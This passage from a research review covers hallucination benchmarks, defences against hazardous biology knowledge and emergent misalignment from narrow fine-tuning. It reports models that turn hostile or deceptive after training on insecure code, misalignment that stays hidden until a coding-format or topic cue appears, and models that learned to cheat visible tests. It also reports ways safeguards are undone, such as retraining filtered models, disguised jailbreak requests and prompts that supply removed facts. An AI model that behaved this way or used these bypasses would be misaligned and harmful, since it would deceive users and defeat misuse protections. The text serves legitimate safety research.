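where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split eight to two, it is 0.50, and if all ten disagree, it is 2.30. Grouping by meaning prevents "15 June" and "the fifteenth of June" from counting as a disagreement.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check in February 2026 on four models that were then among the best. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer was kept. Otherwise, the model declined to answer. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

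| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so all four models score lower if only accuracy counts, but higher if each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

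In the remaining errors, a model was wrong in the same way twice. For Gemini 3 Pro, these make up about one in eight of the answers it still gave. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will probably repeat it every time, so comparing answers detects gaps in knowledge better than it detects copied mistakes. The check also adds a lot of work, since every question needs two answers and a judgement.

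### Looking facts up

A search tool fills the gap by finding documents relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt, so the model can answer from them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2025 in which it reduced hallucination. It works without any change to pretraining, even though the gap arose there. A developer could instead add documents to the pretraining data, but would have to know in advance which facts people will ask about, and retrain the model when the facts change. This counts against the strong form of the fix-at-source assumption.

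It fits the weak form well, though. A developer who knows that the model lacks a fact has a good reason to try search, but has no such reason if the model miscounts letters because of how text is split into tokens, since the word is already in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning helped with the miscounting.

Search and declining also affect wrong answers differently. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 40. Suppose also that it reads documents correctly and can be trained to decline whenever it doesn't know. A search tool that finds 30 of the missing answers leaves it with 90 right and 10 wrong. Training it to decline, without search, leaves 60 right and 40 declined. Using both leaves 90 right and 10 declined. Right-or-wrong grading gives search alone and the combination the same 90 points, so a developer who followed the score would have no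 reason to add training to decline. Kalai and colleagues likewise warn that search is no panacea, because the grading still rewards guessing when search fails.

A product can also check an answer after the model has written it. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A filter that looked up every cited case in a legal database would stop the nonexistent ones, whatever caused the model to invent them. Catching the invented quotations would require comparing them with the judgments. Both checks could miss a real case cited for something the court never decided. They also only block bad citations,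 so finding a good one still requires a search.

### Measurements on recent models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a benchmark of factual recall. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the benchmark, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model fails to get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

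In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent each. Their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent respectively. Only three leading models had an index above zero. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an index of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The table lists each model's accuracy, errors and declined questions, oldest model first. Most of the error figures are accuracy minus the index, and all are approximate. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis and its earlier results page. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon combine its index with the 4.2 per cent hallucination rate that Voss reports. Artificial Analysis has revised the benchmark since 2025, so small differences between old and new models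 mean little.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of wrong answers fell by nearly half, almost entirely because the newer model declined to answer more often. Gemini 4 Carbon goes much further in the same direction. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon but also far more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, the two models tie when a wrong answer loses 0.6 points, and Carbon does better when the penalty is larger.

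The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0 per cent. In September 2026 the model with the lowest rate, at 1 per cent, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

### Is grading the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues make only an indirect case that grading keeps models hallucinating, because they did not train two copies of a model under different grading. They argue that benchmark scores influence which data, designs and training methods developers choose, even if nobody trains on the benchmark itself. The experiment with Qwen3-8B is closer to a direct test, since changing the reward made the same model decline to answer far more often. It shows that training rewards matter, but it does not test whether public leaderboards determine which rewards developers choose.

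Their own results also show that changing the rules of a test is not enough. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, stating that penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. One explanation, consistent with the grading argument, is that earlier training may have favoured guessing in a way that a sentence in the prompt can't undo. Tests of GPT-4 give this some support, because its confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The other possibility is that the models estimate their own accuracy poorly, in which case new grading would help only if training could also improve those estimates.

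Developers also made progress before the benchmarks changed. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when nearly all the major tests gave no credit for doing so. Customer complaints and the risk of lawsuits may be incentive enough. Kalai and colleagues can answer that GPT-5-mini's caution gave it a lower accuracy score than an older model, which is the obstacle they describe. Grading has since begun to change: Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience in its main index. Models improved in many other ways over the same period, so the timing does not show how much the new grading contributed.

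Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, and that scoring by accuracy will keep rewarding guesses on them. The argument is sound, but its practical importance depends on how often people ask such questions. If they rarely do, larger training sets and better search might make models accurate enough that the remaining guesses hardly matter.

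Grading is not one of the four stages, but it influences decisions at all of them. A developer can change the reward in its own training, but not the leaderboards customers use to compare its models with others. The fix that Kalai and colleagues recommend therefore depends mostly on the people who run the benchmarks.

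## Dangerous knowledge and misuse

Misuse can happen even when a model works as its developer intended. It takes a person who wants to do harm and a model that can help. If either were missing, the harm would not happen, so both fit the working definition of an origin. The 2021 catalogue of harms traced misuse to the person, who belongs to none of the four stages. A developer can sometimes choose whom to serve, but it has much more control over the model's abilities, which come largely from the training data.

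Much of the research concerns biological weapons. Researchers avoid testing real weapons knowledge. Instead, some test harmless biology related to weapons, while others remove an ordinary subject, such as medicine, and check how much the model still knows about it. Weapons-related knowledge is often dual-use. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines as well as weapons.

### Where each safeguard breaks the chain

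For a model to help someone build a weapon, it has to learn the relevant facts in pretraining and keep them through post-training. It then has to state them when asked, and the answer has to reach the person. Developers can block any of these steps.

Data filtering stops the model from learning hazardous facts, and unlearning tries to undo the learning. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, trains the model until hazardous text produces internal representations close to a random vector, while those for harmless text stay much the same. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and a deployment filter blocks the request or the answer, but both leave the facts in the weights.

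Of these four, only filtering acts where the knowledge originates. The strong form of the fix-at-source assumption therefore predicts that it should work best.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with adding safeguards after pretraining, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A text search found fewer than two of these terms in about 92 per cent of training documents, which stayed in the data. A small classifier could then judge the rest. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

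The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues accepted that many of them would be harmless. They repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of them right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

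The main alternative was circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text. Some versions added adversarial training to help the model withstand deliberate disturbances to its representations. The table shows which approach left the model with less knowledge of hazardous topics in each test.

| Test | Better safeguard |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking |
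| Harder version, without the options side by side | Filtering, slightly |
| Prompt with examples of answered questions | Circuit breaking |
| Prompt with automatically generated adversarial text | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbing the model's representations | Circuit breaking with adversarial training on multiple choice, filtering on the harder version |
| Further training on hazardous text | Filtering, by far |
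| Further training on harmless text | Filtering, by far |
| Prompt that contains the answer | Circuit breaking |

If users can only send prompts, these results give little reason to prefer filtering. Its main advantage is tamper resistance. Earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking seems to hide knowledge that the model still has, so a little training of almost any kind can bring it back.

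The protection is still cheap to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack on a model from *Deep Ignorance* would need about $50 of computing time. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues consider the harder part. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found in short training runs that the filtered model's advantage can disappear or reverse even when neither model's outputs at release change. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore still relearn it quickly.

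### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular biology paper, but not without it. Filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking still did badly, because circuit breaking interferes with a model's processing of the subject as well as its recall.

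Combining the two safeguards gave the best protection across the attacks, but no model withstood further training followed by a prompt that contained the abstract.

A search tool can supply the missing facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger in such cases, since the person could have searched without it. This is true if the person only needs to find a document, but less convincing if they need help understanding or applying it.

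### Removing tokens instead of documents

GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. Filtering whole documents either leaves such fragments in or removes the harmless text around them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this tradeoff by filtering individual tokens.

The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small can't be usefully tested for weapons knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, much like the goldfish loss. The other version also replaces them with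 a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

The second version worked best. An ordinary model of the same size would need about 1/7,000 of its training to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly below the ordinary model on biology. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

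Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered model. This took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models, a different subject and a different post-training safeguard.

Filtering out medical tokens also made refusal easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Models trained with whole documents removed refused both kinds of question at similar rates. The token-filtering result seems to conflict with the evidence that models need to see toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it has studied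 from one it hasn't, but insults use ordinary words that the model has seen in other settings. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model at a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease.

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge.

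### Viral proteins

Some models are trained on strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. They learn by filling in hidden parts of the string, and biologists use them to predict how mutations will affect a protein. Their developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set.

To find out how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. They measured the correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory results for mutated proteins. From the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.20 without filtering but by only 0.07 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way. Filtering therefore blocked much of what larger models would have learned about viral proteins,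 with almost no effect on what they learned about other proteins.

Training the models on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. Larger models needed more computing, but even the largest needed less than $80 worth. The data is also easier to get than hazardous text, because most of the relevant sequences are public. These figures come from one training run per model, but they suggest that filtering protects best when the missing material is also hard to find.

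### Training against the hazardous text

Filtering throws the hazardous documents away. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the researchers used some of them to make the knowledge harder to acquire later. They trained models on a filtered collection of web pages and regularly interrupted the training to make the models worse at predicting the removed text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

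ordinary step: θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

suppression step: θ → θ + cη∇L′(θ)

Here θ is the weights, η is the step size, L is the loss on the filtered text, L′ is the loss on the removed text, and c sets the suppression strength. The minus sign lowers the loss and the plus sign raises it. Training applied one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps.

The removed subject was again medicine. The table gives results for the largest models, which had about a billion parameters. The middle column shows how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The last column shows how much worse each model did than the unfiltered one on biology questions, measured as an increase in loss.

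| Method | Medical text needed | Harm to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

Attacking a model trained with DETER took about 20 times as much text as attacking one trained with document filtering, with a modest extra loss of performance in biology. The ratio was only 3 in the smallest models, so the method may work better as models grow. But the 2 million tokens needed are only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. When measured on medical questions rather than general medical text, token filtering had matched DETER by the end of a longer attack.

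O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite hazardous documents with false facts, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better on the test.

DETER works during pretraining, when the knowledge would otherwise form, but it does more than remove the cause. In a test on the smallest models, suppression gave some protection without filtering and much more with it. An intervention at the source can therefore work better than only removing the cause.

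### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All these filters depend on finding the hazardous text first. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates more labelling mistakes. They reserve a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Documents labelled hazardous change only the reserved weights. When the model trains on documents labelled harmless, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

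This works partly because, once labelled documents have made the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change those weights too. Zeroing the weights then also removes knowledge learned from the unlabelled documents.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method by using it to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model lost more of this knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Reaching that level took about 6 per cent more computing. Recovering the knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU and between 85 and 92 million after filtering. The method's advantage over filtering was therefore in handling imperfect labels, with little or no gain in tamper resistance.

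In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. With filtering, each version would need its own run.

When half the training data had no labels, the modules did much better than filtering. A filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training. A model with the modules switched off was only as good as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which supported the work, has not used the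 method in any of its Claude models.

### Checking requests and answers

Anthropic does use deployment filters, which are classifiers trained on artificial examples written to fit a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version also added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model.

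Their newer system first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple classifier that needs almost no extra compute because it reads representations the model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Both classifiers judge the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

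The probe and the separate classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Combining them caught more attacks than combining two language models, even though the latter used more compute. This fits the earlier point that safeguards should be built differently so that they fail independently.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in three ways:

- **Detection.** Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions. No method worked on all eight.
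- **Refusals.** On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000.
- **Cost.** The new system used 3.5 per cent as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers.

The detection result is less certain than it looks. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could partly be luck. Experts working outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version completely, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. A person who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

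Even a successful attack may not give the attacker the model's full capabilities. People often get past classifiers by disguising a request, and the disguise makes the task harder for the model. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one such disguise and 49 per cent with another. Other disguises might lower the score less.

Some of the refusals in the real traffic were presumably correct, so fewer than one request in 2,000 was wrongly refused. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so a biologist will probably be refused more often than someone asking for a recipe. The traffic figures don't include the number of harmful requests that got through, which is much harder to measure. All these numbers come from the company that sells the model.

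### Useful knowledge lost, dangerous knowledge inferred

Filtering also makes models less useful to honest users, and this is harder to notice than a refusal because the model lacks the information. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazard classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. It therefore removes about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues saw no general loss of ability, but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

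Anthropic's experiment with filtering had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. At that setting, the model did not get significantly worse at anything else they measured. Stricter filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

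Chen and colleagues' results also show that it is hard to choose a filter without training a model on the filtered data. One classifier did best at sorting artificial test documents, but when they added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained with no filtering. They suspect the cause is that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

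Even a perfect classifier would miss knowledge that a model can work out from harmless text. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found a similar problem in image generators, which still produced unsafe pictures after researchers had removed every training image flagged by any of their checks. The generators apparently combined elements of safe images. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine.

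The evidence from protein models is mixed. Removing one group of viruses from the training data mostly affected predictions about that group, so the models could not easily make up for the missing data with data on other groups. But when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it recovered 63 per cent of the ability it had lost on one test of viral proteins. The same training also improved an unfiltered model, so a gap remained between the two.

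How much a model can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Some laboratory details may be as arbitrary as birthdays, which no model can infer from other facts. Other steps follow from general chemistry or biology, which developers want the model to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours. A broad filter leaves the model less to infer from, but it also removes more of what honest users need.

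It is unclear whether filtering will become more or less effective as models improve. So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with size in text models of up to 5 billion parameters and protein models of up to 3 billion. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, also expects that aggressive filtering will not remain effective as models become more capable.

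### Released weights and hosted services

A model's hazardous knowledge has the same origin whether a company releases the model's weights or runs the model on its own computers, but the best fix differs because someone who wants to do harm can do different things in each case.

| Safeguard | Released weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Lasts until someone trains the knowledge back in or puts it in the prompt | Lasts, but honest experts lose the knowledge too |
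| Unlearning | A little further training can undo it | Lasts longer if users can't train the model |
| Refusal training | A little further training can undo it | Stops simple requests, but some prompts get around it |
| Deployment filter | The user can leave it out | Checks every exchange, and the company can update it |

As in the earlier worked example, the value of a deployment filter depends on the share of uses it covers. For misuse, the relevant uses are those by people who mean harm, and they have the strongest reason to run the model without the filter. A filter could therefore cover 99 per cent of a released model's uses and still give almost no protection against misuse. *Deep Ignorance* accordingly limits the case for suppressing knowledge after training to models that people can reach only through an interface the developer monitors.

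That leaves changes to pretraining as the best option for released weights, and some companies have adopted them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such filters work, because companies publish few details about their training data. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still train the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. If a company later finds that its filter was too weak, it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

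For a hosted service, a deployment filter is usually the better first choice. Users can't remove it, and it can catch a dangerous answer whether the facts came from pretraining, a search tool or the user's own prompt. Filtering the pretraining data covers only the first of these sources. It is still useful as a second layer, because the model then contains fewer dangerous facts for an attacker who gets past the deployment filter to extract, and because it would still work if someone stole the weights.

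A hosted service can also address the other origin of misuse, the person, by giving users different access. The company could switch on a virology module only for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with a database of dual-use papers. This would work because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. That ability is a weakness when anyone can download the weights, but it is useful when the company controls who gets the papers.

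## Misaligned behaviour learned from narrow training data

A filter can screen for dangerous knowledge because the documents that teach a subject are about that subject. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something that none of its examples mention. Researchers study this by introducing the cause themselves, so they know the exact origin without tracing it. Their experiments are a good test of whether knowing the origin is enough to choose a fix.

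### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave hostile or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

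Researchers usually test a model by asking it eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another model judge whether each answer is misaligned, meaning roughly malicious or harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original rate as 20 per cent, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the insecure answers were not broadly misaligned on the standard questions either, if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the misalignment depended both on the flawed code and on the assistant giving it to people who hadn't asked for it.

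Training on bad advice also causes misaligned behaviour, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found with eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not cause misaligned behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by breaking GPT-4o's internal representations into simpler features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Because a malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, fine-tuning on such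 advice would strengthen that character, along with its other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web pages about villains and domination. If the persona explanation is right, the failure has one origin in the fine-tuning data and another in pretraining. But removing every villain from the pretraining text would remove a lot of literature, and might make the model worse at recognising villainy, just as filtering out toxic language made models worse at recognising toxicity.

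Some of the data that causes emergent misalignment contains no harmful content, so a filter for such content would not remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Deleting or correcting the bad examples

Leaving all the bad examples out of the training data prevents the misalignment, but leaving out only some of them achieves much less, because the ones a filter misses may be enough to cause it. Paulo and colleagues found that a small share of the bad career advice was enough.

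Epifano compared deleting bad training answers with correcting them. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chat examples. He then deleted a random quarter or half of the bad answers, or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers on a longer version of the standard test.

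| Bad medical answers | A quarter changed | Half changed |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Deleted | 26.8 | 26.3 |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5 | 14.1 |

Each version had only three training runs, so the small effect of deleting a quarter of the bad answers could be chance. Correcting them had a much clearer effect. Rewording the answers while keeping the bad advice showed no clear benefit, which suggests that the correct content made the difference. Epifano also kept all the bad advice and added careful answers about bicycles, pets and other unrelated subjects. The rate fell to 22.7 per cent, lower than after deleting half of the bad answers.

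Multiple-choice medical exams would not have revealed the damage. Every version scored within a point of the original model on these exams, although a judge's scores for the quality of the versions' medical advice differed by more than fifty points out of a hundred.

### Diluting the bad examples

Adding good examples may not make the bad ones harmless, even when a test finds no misalignment. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the test still found none.

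Dubiński and colleagues checked whether dilution had really removed the misalignment. They mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. They asked the eight questions on their own and again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. This prompt resembled the format of the insecure examples but didn't ask for anything harmful. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

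| Model and prompt | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question alone | under 0.4 | under 0.4 |
| GPT-4o, coding format | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, question alone | under 2.1 | under 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1, coding format | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Dilution worked almost perfectly when judged by the plain questions, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure. With the coding format, it hardly worked for GPT-4o and only partly worked for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5 per cent of the data.

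Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that a model can fit the bad examples either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only when a prompt looks like those examples. If the data also includes a lot of ordinary chat, changing everywhere would make the model worse at predicting that chat, so training should favour the second option. When a prompt does have the right format, the model still misbehaves on many subjects, as a model trained only on the bad examples does.

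A topic can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes with poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes. When one recipe in five was poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

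### Further training on good examples

A developer who discovers the problem after fine-tuning can train the model again on good examples, which seems to be easy. Wang and colleagues reduced the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent with 120 examples of secure code. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

Some of these quick recoveries may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similar recovery came largely from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. But Epifano compared training sets with answers of similar length and found that the type of good example still mattered. Further training on 1,712 corrected medical answers cut his model's misalignment rate from 28.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the same number of ordinary chat examples cut it to 14.9 per cent.

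Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrected versions of the original answers, leaving 2.5 per cent misalignment. It therefore helped to know that the misalignment came from medical advice, but not which answers had caused it. This illustrates the weak form of the fix-at-source assumption. Epifano did not test whether a cue could bring the misalignment back.

Dubiński and colleagues ran that test on GPT-4o. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 0.1 per cent of the time on the plain questions and 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding format. The original model gave none in that format. Further training was thus far more effective than dilution, but it did not eliminate misaligned answers with the coding format.

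Much more misalignment can remain in realistic training setups. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models no longer showed misalignment in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

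Inoculation prompting keeps all the bad examples but adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. The developer then omits the instruction when people use the model. To illustrate this, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

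The likely reason is that the instruction already makes a Spanish answer probable, so the model's general habits need to change less during training. The classroom control fits the same explanation, because a request for insecure code gives the assistant an innocent reason to write it.

Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. The instruction nearly eliminated misaligned answers for three kinds of training data, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, an instruction describing the subtle errors in the assistant's programs also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the errors did not.

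*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by a separate team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the method on programs that cheat to pass a visible test and fail on other inputs. The team told a Qwen model during training to write such programs. Every training answer cheated, yet with two of the four instructions they tried, the model later wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had evidently learned something about programming from the bad answers without learning to cheat.

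The instructions that best produced the bad behaviour before training usually worked best as inoculations, which gives developers a way to choose an instruction. But the wording can matter a lot. In a test of whether models would agree with a user's wrong answer, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Anthropic adds that training for more passes through the data sometimes weakened the method.

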